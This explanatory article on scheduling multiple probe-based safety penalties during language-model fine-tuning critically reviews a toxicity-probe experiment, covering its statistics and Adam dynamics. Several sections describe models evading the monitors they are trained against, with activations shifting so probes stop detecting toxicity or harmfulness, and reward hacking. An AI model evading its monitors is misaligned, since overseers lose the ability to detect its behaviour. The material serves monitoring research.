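# Training with Several Auxiliary Penalties: Averaging, Round Robin and Random Switching

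## Auxiliary penalties and three ways to schedule them

An auxiliary penalty is a term that a developer adds to a machine-learning model's main training objective to discourage some property of the model, such as toxic or dishonest output. The penalty usually comes from a monitor, which is any detector of unwanted behaviour. A high monitor score produces a high penalty, and training adjusts the model to lower the score.

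Developers often have more than one monitor. These may be several detectors of the same behaviour, each built from different data, or detectors of different behaviours. To combine the penalties, developers can average all of them at every training step, work through them one at a time in a fixed order, or draw one at random for each batch of training data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared these three schedules using toxicity detectors on a small language model.

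### Training with a penalty

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written θ. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of training examples. The gradient g of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

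```
θ ← θ − α · g
```

The learning rate α sets the length of the move. Training repeats this step thousands of times, each time on a new batch.

Most developers use a refinement of this rule called Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of recent squared gradients. It moves the parameter by roughly α · m/√v, where α is the learning rate. At the default settings, each new gradient enters m with a weight of 0.1 and v with a weight of 0.001, so m reflects about the last ten steps and v about the last thousand. Dividing by √v keeps each step close to or below the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant also leaves the steps unchanged, because the constant cancels between m and √v.

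A variant, AdamW, has been the standard optimizer for most large language models, according to *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026). Muon, a newer optimizer, can outperform AdamW in pretraining, but developers still rarely use it for fine-tuning, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026). Developers usually add safety penalties during fine-tuning.

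With a penalty P, the loss becomes

```
L = L_main + λ · P
```

where L_main is the main objective and λ, the penalty weight, is an exchange rate between the two. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. At λ = 10, a fall of 0.02 in the penalty is worth a rise of up to 0.2 in the main loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, treat the formula as a softened version of a strict rule, "minimise the main loss while keeping the penalty below some tolerance", and point out that a finite λ need not enforce the rule exactly.

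Adam ignores the overall scale of the loss, so λ mainly controls the penalty's share of the gradient. One way to choose λ is therefore to compare the sizes of the two gradients. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) sets the weights so that the penalty's gradient is about as long as the main gradient on a calibration batch of 56 responses.

### Linear probes as a source of penalties

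Some monitors read text. These are typically separate language models that inspect the monitored model's inputs and outputs. Others read the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation monitor, or probe, as a lightweight classifier that reads activations.

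Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes detected cyber-attack requests about as well as a prompted language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs such probes on Gemini.

The simplest type is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a tool for studying what the layers of a network encode. To fit one for toxicity, a developer collects texts with labels (toxic or harmless), runs them through the model and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. The probe consists of a weight vector w and a number b, which turn h into a score s and a probability p:

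```
s = w · h + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

The developer looks for the w and b that push p towards 1 on toxic texts and towards 0 on harmless ones. The usual method, described for example in *Telling FIBS* (2026), is to minimise the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·s)) over the labelled texts, where y is +1 for a toxic text and −1 for a harmless one. The language model stays frozen.

Using the probe as a penalty reverses these roles. The developer now freezes w and b, sets P = p and lets the language model change. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient:

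```
∂P/∂θ = p(1 − p) · w · ∂h/∂θ
```

Each training step pushes the activation h backwards along the direction w, and backpropagation converts that push into small changes to the parameters of the layers below. Wehner and Fritz used this form of penalty. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and drops to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the push is very small for the texts that the probe scores as most toxic.

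Other penalty functions avoid this. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* uses log(1 + e^s), whose slope approaches 1 as the score rises. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses max(0, 1 + s), whose slope is 1 when the score is above −1 and 0 when it is below.

A probe can also influence training without any gradient passing through it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, so a developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward. Fel and colleagues call this a detached score. It changes which responses the model tends to produce, while an attached score also changes the activations that go with any given response. This difference affects whether the probe still works after training.

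### Two training methods and one measure of detection

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on a chosen set of example texts. The main loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to these texts, and the formula above adds the penalty to this loss.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It compares the model π with a frozen reference copy π_ref:

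```
r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )
L_DPO = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )
```

Here σ is the same squashing function that turns a probe's score into a probability, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Training raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. In DPO, developers usually use monitors to label the pairs. They score several candidate responses with a monitor, then mark the lowest-scoring one as preferred and the highest-scoring one as rejected. No gradient flows through the monitor. With several monitors, scheduling means choosing which monitor labels each pair.

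Researchers commonly measure how well a monitor works by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the chance that the monitor scores a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three toxic texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless texts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The probe scores the toxic text higher in eight of the nine toxic–harmless pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

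Halving all six scores leaves their order and the AUC unchanged, but an alarm set at 0.5, which used to catch two of the three toxic texts, now catches none. This case is realistic because a penalty pushes scores down, so a high AUC after training does not guarantee that a monitor still works at its old threshold.

### The schedules

There are K penalties, numbered 0 to K − 1. The block length B is the number of consecutive batches for which one penalty stays in use.

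```
AVERAGED USE
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    P = (P[0] + P[1] + ... + P[K−1]) / K     # K evaluations
    update model on L_main + λ · P

ROUND ROBIN
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    k = floor(t / B) mod K
    update model on L_main + λ · P[k]        # 1 evaluation

RANDOM SWITCHING
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    k = random integer from 0 to K−1
    update model on L_main + λ · P[k]        # 1 evaluation
```

Wehner and Fritz label these "average", "timed_switch" and "random_switch". With three penalties and a block length of two, round robin uses the penalties in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and then starts again. Each penalty gets the same number of batches over a full cycle, while random switching equalizes the counts only on average. Some developers sum the penalties without dividing by K, which is equivalent to averaging them with a penalty weight K times as large. This difference is easy to miss when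 comparing values of λ between experiments.

The amount of extra computation depends on the monitor. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for one pass through a model with eight billion parameters. Ten such probes add about five millionths to the work of that pass, and they can share a single backward pass because they use the same activations. Saving computation is therefore no reason to switch between linear probes instead of averaging their penalties. It is a serious reason when each penalty comes from a separate language model that has to process every response, because averaging then requires K model runs per response instead of one.

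If all K penalties had the same gradient, the three schedules would produce identical training runs. The runs can differ only to the extent that the gradients do. The most extreme case is gradient conflict, where the gradients of two objectives have negative cosine similarity, so a small gradient step that lowers one objective raises the other.

A fourth option is worst-case use, in which only the highest penalty counts:

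```
P = max(P[0], P[1], ..., P[K−1])             # K evaluations
```

If three probes return 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, averaging gives a penalty of 0.4 and taking the worst case gives 0.9. Taking the worst case is familiar from work on reward models, which score responses for reinforcement learning. There, the equivalent of the highest penalty is the lowest reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for using the lowest reward because, with a mean, training can still exploit one faulty member that scores bad responses too generously. The lowest reward is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate.

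*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean and the worst case as opposite ends of a single rule. The developer sets the position between them by choosing how pessimistic to be about errors in the scores. Both are still used. The baselines in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) include an equal average, a 90/10 weighted sum and a minimum.

Worst-case use is a form of switching, since only one penalty shapes the update for a given score, but the choice of penalty depends on the model's current state rather than on a fixed schedule or a random draw. If poor calibration makes one probe always score higher than the rest, the others never have any influence.

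### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by a very large amount.

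A probe penalty falls if the model becomes less toxic, but it also falls if the model stays just as toxic and its activations shift so that w · h is smaller. The gradient favours whichever change lowers the loss most readily. There is plenty of room for the second change because the probe constrains one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space and leaves the other 4,095 free. A detector may therefore stop tracking the behaviour when a developer trains against it, which is why some researchers object to training on monitors at all.

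*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes experiments in which models that comply with harmful requests were trained against harmfulness probes. With frozen probes, which stay fixed throughout training, the probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and probe type. With updated probes, which are refitted after each change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially.

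Fel and colleagues call the failure "circumvention". They avoid the more common term "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal. They describe three ways it can happen: the concept can drift to a direction that the probe does not read, vanish from the layer, or survive in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect.

### Behaviour and detectability

The choice of schedule could matter in two ways. First, it could change how the trained model behaves, for instance how often it writes something toxic. Measuring this requires a metric not used in training, such as an independent classifier applied to responses to new prompts.

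It could also change how well monitors work afterwards, and the effect may depend on the monitor. Training monitors supplied the penalties. Held-out monitors are ones the developer kept out of training to use as a check. A retrained probe is a new probe that the developer fits to the model's activations after training. If only the training monitors lose accuracy, the model has learned to evade those monitors in particular. If held-out monitors fail too, the change is broader. If even a retrained linear probe does poorly, the information is no longer present in linear form at that layer, though it may persist elsewhere or in another form.

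Good behaviour and working monitors do not always go together. Fel and colleagues trained models against a probe for reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) and let gradients pass through the probe's score. The models cheated less, but the original probe became much less accurate, though a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept. In the frozen-probe experiments on harmfulness, the original probes also failed and newly fitted ones could still detect harmfulness, but the bad behaviour continued. A schedule might likewise keep ten probes accurate without making the model any less toxic, and a toxicity rate alone would not show whether the probes still worked.

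## A direct comparison of the schedules with toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz compared averaging, round robin and random switching in an appendix to decide which to use in the rest of their paper. They report twelve toxicity rates, and round robin's are the lowest on average. This is so far the only direct comparison of all three schedules on safety monitors.

### The experiment

Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a Google language model with about one billion parameters, on 10,000 toxic comments. Without a penalty, fine-tuning raised the share of toxic responses to test prompts from 22% to 40%. An ideal penalty would keep the rate near 22% while still letting the model learn from the comments.

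The penalties came from ten linear probes applied to the activations at layer 20. A configuration file for the model on Hugging Face lists 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers, which would put layer 20 about three-quarters of the way through. The paper instead refers to 34 layers. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe by logistic regression on a different sample of 500 comments, reasoning that this would make the probes less likely to share the same blind spots. They then froze all ten.

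Wehner and Fritz measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors to check that the probes differed. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. The average over all pairs was 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33, which they describe as substantial diversity.

Even the least similar pair of probes still overlaps far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Because every cosine is positive, moving an activation backwards along one probe's weight vector also lowers the other nine scores, by roughly a quarter as much on average. The ten penalties therefore mostly push activations the same way, so a schedule has little gradient conflict to manage. Some of the remaining difference between the probes is probably estimation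 error, since 500 comments are too few to determine 1,152 weights precisely. Ten probes fitted this way would differ even if the model represented toxicity along a single direction.

During fine-tuning, the probes scored activations from the training comments, not from text the model generated. The total loss is therefore lowest for a model that predicts toxic comments well while its layer-20 activations score as harmless. Training might also make the model's writing less toxic, but the loss does not directly reward this.

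Wehner and Fritz trained one model for each schedule at each of four penalty weights, and tested each model on 100 prompts.

### The toxicity rates

| Schedule | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged use | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.3875 |
| Random switching | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.3925 |
| Round robin | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.3475 |

For comparison, the rate was 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.40 after fine-tuning without a penalty.

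None of the schedules came close to preventing the rise in toxicity. Fine-tuning without a penalty added 0.18 to the toxicity rate. On average, round robin removed about 0.05 of that, averaged use about 0.01 and random switching less than 0.01. The best single run, round robin at λ = 100, removed 0.08, which is less than half. Two runs, averaged use at λ = 10 and random switching at λ = 100, produced models slightly more toxic than the one trained without a penalty.

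Raising the penalty weight a thousandfold also made little difference. The mean rate across the three schedules was 0.37 at both λ = 1 and λ = 1000. With the averaging schedule, the weakest penalty gave the lowest toxicity. One would expect this if the model mostly learned to evade the probes rather than become less toxic. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes similar evasion of frozen probes.

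Wehner and Fritz conclude that round robin works best, and use it for all their later fine-tuning runs with several probes. Those runs use λ = 1, the only weight in the table at which round robin did not have the lowest rate (0.37, compared with 0.36 for averaged use). The evidence for round robin comes entirely from the three larger weights, where its mean rate was 0.34, compared with 0.397 for averaged use.

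The later runs also give reason to doubt that the choice of schedule matters much at λ = 1. In the paper's main comparison, a model trained against one probe, which needs no schedule, had the same toxicity rate (0.35) as a model trained against all ten.

### The proposed explanation

Wehner and Fritz suggest that round robin does better because it gives each probe "deterministic, balanced exposure" to the training data, which makes the penalty more stable and effective. This could explain an advantage over random switching, which might by chance use some probes more than others, but not over averaging, which is also deterministic and balanced because it applies every probe to every batch.

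Even with random switching, the imbalance is probably small. With ten comments per batch, for example, one pass through the data takes 1,000 batches. Random switching would then use each probe for 100 batches on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Most probes would get between 90 and 110 batches, and that variation seems too small to cancel nearly all of the penalty's benefit.

The table also does not show that round robin is more stable. Wehner and Fritz describe random switching as the least consistent of the three schedules, but its rates vary the least across values of λ, ranging from 0.38 to 0.41. The rates range from 0.32 to 0.37 for round robin and from 0.36 to 0.42 for averaging.

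If round robin does have a real advantage, a more likely source is that it can apply the same probe many times in a row, which neither of the other schedules can do. The number of repeats depends on the block length, which the paper does not state beyond saying that each probe gets a fixed allocation of batches. In the example with 1,000 batches, a block length of 1 would bring each probe back every ten batches, while a block length of 100 would use each probe for 100 consecutive batches and never return to it. The published result could come from either of these very different training runs, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or use its winning schedule has to guess the block length.

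### Sampling error

With only 100 prompts per model, chance alone can move a toxicity rate by several points. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. For a rate p measured on n responses, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

```
SE = sqrt( p · (1 − p) / n )
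```

At p = 0.35 and n = 100, the standard error is about 0.048. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors each way, so a measured rate of 0.35 is compatible with true rates from about 0.25 to 0.45. Every rate in the table falls inside that range.

Even this may be slightly optimistic for small tests. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true scores and found that the usual 95% interval contained them only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is worst for scores near 0 or 1, so it matters less here. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays accurate in small samples. For the lowest rate in the table, 0.32, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.42, which includes the rate without any penalty, 0.40.

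Averaging over the four penalty weights helps, because each row then rests on 400 responses. Round robin produced 139 toxic responses, averaged use 155 and random switching 157. If all 400 responses in a row are independent, each row mean has a standard error of about 0.024. The standard error of a difference between two independent means is

```
SE(A − B) = sqrt( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )
```

which comes to about 0.034. The gap of 0.04 between round robin and averaged use is only 1.2 times as large. By the usual standard it would have to be about twice as large to count as more than chance.

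Wehner and Fritz also picked the winner after seeing the results, which favours whichever schedule was luckiest. If all three schedules had the same true toxicity rate, the highest and lowest row means would still differ by about 0.041 on average, given the standard error of 0.024 per row. The actual difference is 0.045. Round robin's three wins in four columns are no more decisive, because if the schedules were equal, some schedule would win at least three columns about a third of the time.

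### Shared prompts

These calculations assume that the results for different models are independent, which is probably false because researchers normally test all their models on the same prompts. Some prompts produce a toxic response from almost any model and others from almost none. A set with more prompts of the first kind raises every model's rate but largely preserves the differences between schedules, so the comparison can be more precise than the individual rates.

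How much more precise depends on how closely the models agree about which prompts lead to toxic responses. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two models in the table. If ρ is the same for every pair, the standard error of the difference between two row means becomes

```
SE = 0.034 · sqrt( 1 − ρ )
```

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that on most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models that answer the same questions is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and lowers the standard error here from 0.034 to 0.024. The gap between round robin and averaged use is then about 1.7 standard errors, closer to the usual threshold but still below it.

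The rates in the table suggest an even higher correlation. If the results were independent, the four rates in each row should have a standard deviation of about 0.048, even if λ had no effect. Their actual standard deviation is only about 0.021. A spread this small would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, so the models almost certainly share prompts and respond to them similarly. The implied correlation is about 0.8, which reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.015.

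On this reading, the result looks much better for Wehner and Fritz, because the gap is now 2.7 standard errors. An analysis of variance, which tests whether the rows differ by more than expected from the scatter within them, gives a p-value of about 0.025. If the schedules were equal, differences this large would occur in about one in 40 experiments. Also allowing for differences between the four penalty weights raises the p-value to about 0.055.

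So round robin's advantage is not obviously a fluke of sampling, at least on these prompts. But this more favourable calculation estimates the noise from the variation between four runs on one set of 100 prompts. As Wang points out, repeated runs on the same questions cannot show how much the result would change with different questions. Round robin might happen to suit these prompts. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the four runs in a row as separate trials of the schedule.

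### One random seed

Training a model involves chance, as does testing it. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices made during training, including the order of the training data. Changing the seed can change the final model even when everything else stays the same. Wehner and Fritz trained each combination of schedule and weight with only one seed.

Changing the random seed can have a large effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, then repeated the run with two other seeds. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. They estimated that this training noise was roughly twice the sampling error, and larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. The extra runs overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

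In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), language models fine-tuned with five different seeds also varied widely on several standard language-understanding tasks. The most variable task had a reported variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of more than four percentage points.

Neither result gives the training noise for toxicity in Gemma-3-1B. Training noise can differ greatly between measures, even within one set of runs. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek, for example, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the standard deviation of their scores at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

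In the schedule comparison, the small scatter within rows rules out very large training noise that affects each run separately, but it gives little information about noise that affects a whole row. If all four round-robin runs used the same seed, they probably processed the same comments in the same order, and so paired the same comments with the same probes. A lucky pairing could have lowered all four rates at once. If such luck shifted each schedule's mean by 0.02, the standard error of the difference would rise from 0.015 to about 0.032, and the gap would again be little more than one standard error.

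Shifts of 0.02 do seem to occur. A ten-probe run in the paper's main results appears to use the same settings as round robin at λ = 1, but its toxicity rate is 0.35, compared with 0.37 in the schedule comparison. The baseline in the main results is 0.38, compared with 0.40 for training without a penalty in the schedule comparison. These two baselines should be equivalent, even though the paper labels the first "Classifier", after a toxicity detector that scores text. Such a detector gives a fixed training comment the same score whatever the model's parameters are, so adding the score to the loss would contribute no gradient. Both differences are half the gap between round robin and averaged use.

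Wehner and Fritz acknowledge "substantial metric noise during training" and recommend several training runs and larger test sets. By a standard formula, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos also use, a developer who wanted a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04 would need about six seeds per schedule if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, and about 26 if it is 0.044. Each model would also need a much larger test, because sampling error alone requires about 3,000 independent responses per schedule, compared with the 400 in the table. The experiment would not need much compute, since the model has one billion parameters and the training set has 10,000 short texts.

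### Probe accuracy

For the schedule comparison, Wehner and Fritz report only how often the models wrote something toxic, not how well any probe could still detect toxicity afterwards. They did measure this in their main experiments, where probes lost only a little accuracy. But their fine-tuning runs with ten probes all used round robin, so they have no matching figures for averaging or random switching.

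Round robin could leave the probes less accurate than averaging does if a long block gives the model time to evade one probe thoroughly. It could also leave them more accurate, if each new probe undoes some of the model's evasion of the previous one. Wehner and Fritz could have found out just by running their existing probes on the twelve models they had already trained.

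## How each schedule changes the parameter updates

With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, averaging, round robin and random switching all move a model in the same direction and, on average, by the same distance. If the schedules produce different models, as the toxicity rates in Wehner and Fritz suggest, the difference must come from the length of individual steps, the noise of random draws, the optimizer, or each step's effect on the next gradients.

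### The first-order result

Let g_main be the gradient of the main objective and g_k the gradient of penalty k. One step of averaged use moves the parameters by

```
−α · ( g_main + λ · (g_1 + ... + g_K) / K )
```

A step of either switching schedule replaces the mean with a single g_k. If the learning rate α is small, the gradients barely change over a few steps, so they can be treated as constants. After K steps of round robin with a block length of 1, each penalty has contributed once, and the total movement is

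```
−α · ( K · g_main + λ · (g_1 + ... + g_K) )
```

K steps of averaging change the parameters by exactly the same amount and in the same direction as one full round-robin cycle. K steps of random switching produce the same change on average, because each penalty has a 1/K chance of selection at every step.

Using one penalty at a time gives the penalties the same overall strength as averaging them. With ten probes, averaging gives each one a tenth of the weight at every step, while switching gives each one full weight at a tenth of the steps. A developer can therefore change the schedule without changing λ.

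This is a first-order result, meaning that it keeps terms proportional to α and drops terms in α² and higher powers. It assumes that the gradients stay roughly constant over a whole cycle, which is less plausible with long blocks. It also assumes that the optimizer simply adds up the gradients, which Adam does not do.

### Step length and noise

Although the total movement is the same, the individual steps are not. Suppose ten penalty gradients each have length 1, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25, the average that Wehner and Fritz found for their probes' weight vectors. For K unit gradients with pairwise cosine c, the mean gradient has length

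```
sqrt( (1 + (K − 1) · c) / K ) = sqrt( 3.25 / 10 ) ≈ 0.57
```

A single penalty gradient is about 1.75 times as long as the average of all ten, but it does not produce faster progress. Both have a component of 0.57 along the shared direction. Each single gradient also has a sideways component of 0.82 that is specific to its penalty, and these sideways components cancel over a full round-robin cycle.

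With random switching, the sideways movements cancel only partly, because some penalties come up more often than others. After T steps, the movement along the shared direction is 0.57 · T and the typical sideways error is 0.82 · √T, both in units of α · λ. The error is 46% as large as the shared movement after ten steps and less than 5% as large after 1,000. The noise therefore matters much less over a whole fine-tuning run than over a short stretch.

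*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) describes the same contrast for batches of training data. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on one batch at a time.) If a developer draws each batch independently, the noise is proportional to the learning rate. If the developer shuffles the data and uses each example once, the noise in the flatter regions of the loss comes only from second-order terms, so it is usually smaller. Random switching corresponds to drawing batches independently, and round robin corresponds to shuffling.

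Longer steps can also trigger gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens any gradient above a fixed length. If the limit is 0.8 and a penalty dominates the loss, clipping would leave the averaged gradient of 0.57 unchanged but shorten every single-penalty gradient by a fifth. Both switching schedules would then make 20% less progress than averaging.

### Why probe cosines are only a rough guide

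The figure of 0.57 uses the cosines between probe weights, but the training run depends on the cosines between parameter gradients. The two can differ considerably. The chain rule turns the weight vector w_k of a probe with output p_k into the parameter gradient

```
g_k = p_k(1 − p_k) · Jᵀ w_k
```

where J is a matrix that describes how the activations respond to small changes in the parameters. The factor p_k(1 − p_k) changes only the length of the gradient. Multiplying by Jᵀ can change the angles too, because some activation directions are easier to shift than others.

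Whether two probes' parameter gradients agree or conflict depends on the model as well as on the probes' weights. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −0.6) have a cosine of 0.24. If training can shift the first activation twice as easily as the second, the parameter gradients are proportional to (2, 1) and (2, −0.6), and their cosine rises to 0.73. If the second activation is twice as easy to shift, the gradients are proportional to (1, 2) and (1, −1.2), and their cosine falls to −0.40.

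Two details of Wehner and Fritz's method make such a difference likely. They standardized the activations before fitting the probes, so the reported cosines apply to rescaled activations rather than the model's original ones. They also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This limits how the activations can change.

A developer can compare the penalties' gradients directly by running one backward pass per penalty on the same batch. For the probe cosines that Wehner and Fritz report, about 0.17 to 0.33, the formula gives a mean gradient 0.50 to 0.63 times as long as a single penalty's gradient. This ratio would be close to 1 if the gradients were nearly parallel and 0.32 if they were unrelated.

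### How Adam breaks the equality

Adam divides each parameter's recent average gradient, m, by the square root of its recent average squared gradient, √v. The schedules have roughly the same m but different v, because the average of several numbers' squares is larger than the square of the numbers' average unless the numbers are all equal.

Suppose two penalties have gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter, which average to 1. Averaging the penalties gives Adam a gradient of 1 at every step, so m = 1, v = 1 and the parameter moves by α. If the penalties alternate instead, m stays near 1 but v is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the parameter moves by only α/√5, or about 0.45α, per step.

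The ten gradients with pairwise cosine 0.25 give a similar result. Switching moves the model along the shared direction at about 0.57 times the speed of averaging. This idealized case assumes that the penalties dominate the loss, their gradients stay fixed, their disagreement is spread evenly over the parameters, and the penalty changes at every step. The factor is again 0.57 because the length of the mean gradient relative to a single gradient also determines the ratio of m to √v.

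The slowdown shrinks when the main objective contributes more of the gradient. Let M be the length of the main gradient, and suppose it is perpendicular to the penalty gradients. The speed of switching relative to averaging is then

```
sqrt( (M² + 0.325 · λ²) / (M² + λ²) )
```

The ratio is 0.81 when the main gradient is as long as one weighted penalty gradient, and 0.97 when it is three times as long. The effect would probably be even smaller in real training, because the main gradient varies from batch to batch, which increases v under every schedule.

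The slowdown also applies to the main objective, because the whole update uses the same v. Switching under Adam therefore acts more like lowering the learning rate than lowering the penalty weight. A developer who sees a difference between averaging and switching could check whether it disappears after adjusting the learning rate.

This calculation does not predict the ranking in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity table. It predicts the same slowdown for round robin and random switching, yet round robin had the lowest average toxicity, while random switching was about level with averaging. A slowdown could also raise or lower toxicity, because a slower run makes less progress against the probes but learns less from the toxic comments. Wehner and Fritz do not name their optimizer, so the calculation may not apply to their runs.

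### When one penalty sets the step size for the rest

The penalties in these examples have gradients of equal magnitude. If one penalty's gradients are much larger than the others', Adam's shared statistics create a further problem. *AdaTask* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once. A task with large gradients increases v for the parameters it shares with other tasks, so Adam takes smaller steps on those parameters, including for tasks whose own gradients are small.

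Yang and colleagues measured this with a model trained to label the objects in street scenes and estimate their distance. When they weighted the tasks equally, the labelling task accounted for most of the recent squared updates in 99% of the shared parameters. Their remedy, AdaTask, keeps a separate m and v for each task. It lowered the absolute error of the distance estimates from 0.0152 to 0.0128 and left labelling accuracy almost unchanged. On a synthetic problem with a stronger imbalance, it lowered the weaker task's error from 0.217 to 0.070 but raised the dominant task's error from 0.011 to 0.042.

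The same imbalance could arise between probes. A probe whose output is near 0.5 produces a much larger gradient than one whose output is near 0 or 1, because of the factor p(1 − p). Since v reflects about the last thousand steps, the probe with the larger gradient would keep shrinking the others' steps on their turns. If two penalties alternate and have gradients of 10 and 1 for some parameter, v is about 50, so the second contributes roughly 0.14α per turn, compared with α if it had its own statistics.

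Yang and colleagues did not compare schedules or use safety monitors, so their results support the mechanism but not a particular choice of schedule for probes. AdaTask would also change the effect of the penalty weight λ. If each penalty has its own m and v, multiplying that penalty by λ multiplies both m and √v by λ, which then cancels in Adam's division. A developer would have to apply the weight after the division instead. AdaTask also needs memory for each penalty's statistics, but the amount is small with LoRA because there are few trainable parameters.

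### Optimizer memory and the order of penalties

Adam's memory also makes the order of the penalties matter more. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, compared short training runs that used the same data in different orders. The effect of reordering is proportional to α² with plain gradient descent, but to α with momentum (a running average of gradients, like Adam's m) or AdamW.

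This happens because m spreads each gradient's effect over many steps. With Adam's default setting, a gradient from the first step of a 16-step window has had about 82% of its effect by the end of the window, while one from the last step has had only 10%. Sweeney confirmed the difference on a one-billion-parameter language model. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the effect of order with momentum and cut it to a quarter without momentum.

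If the gradients stay fixed and training continues, the optimizer eventually applies the rest of each gradient. In a long round-robin run, this delay therefore mainly reduces the influence of the penalties used in the last few dozen steps. If one probe behaves differently from the rest, a developer should check whether training stopped soon after that probe's turn.

Sweeney's results also show how easily data order can decide a close comparison. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random data orders for each. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the gap in held-out text loss between one run of each mixture had the opposite sign from the average gap 16.5% of the time. At 0.0002, this rose to 43.7%, and the noise due to order was nearly four times as large. Sweeney measured loss, not toxicity, but his model size and training method resemble those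 in Wehner and Fritz's single-seed experiment.

### The second-order terms

Even without Adam, the schedules differ slightly because each step changes the gradients that the next one uses. If the parameters move by a small amount d, a penalty's gradient changes from g to about g + H · d, where H is the penalty's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives).

Suppose there are two penalties and the developer uses penalty 1 first. The first step moves the parameters by −α · g_1, so the gradient of penalty 2 is now g_2 − α · H_2 · g_1. After the second step, the total movement is

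```
−α · (g_1 + g_2) + α² · H_2 · g_1
```

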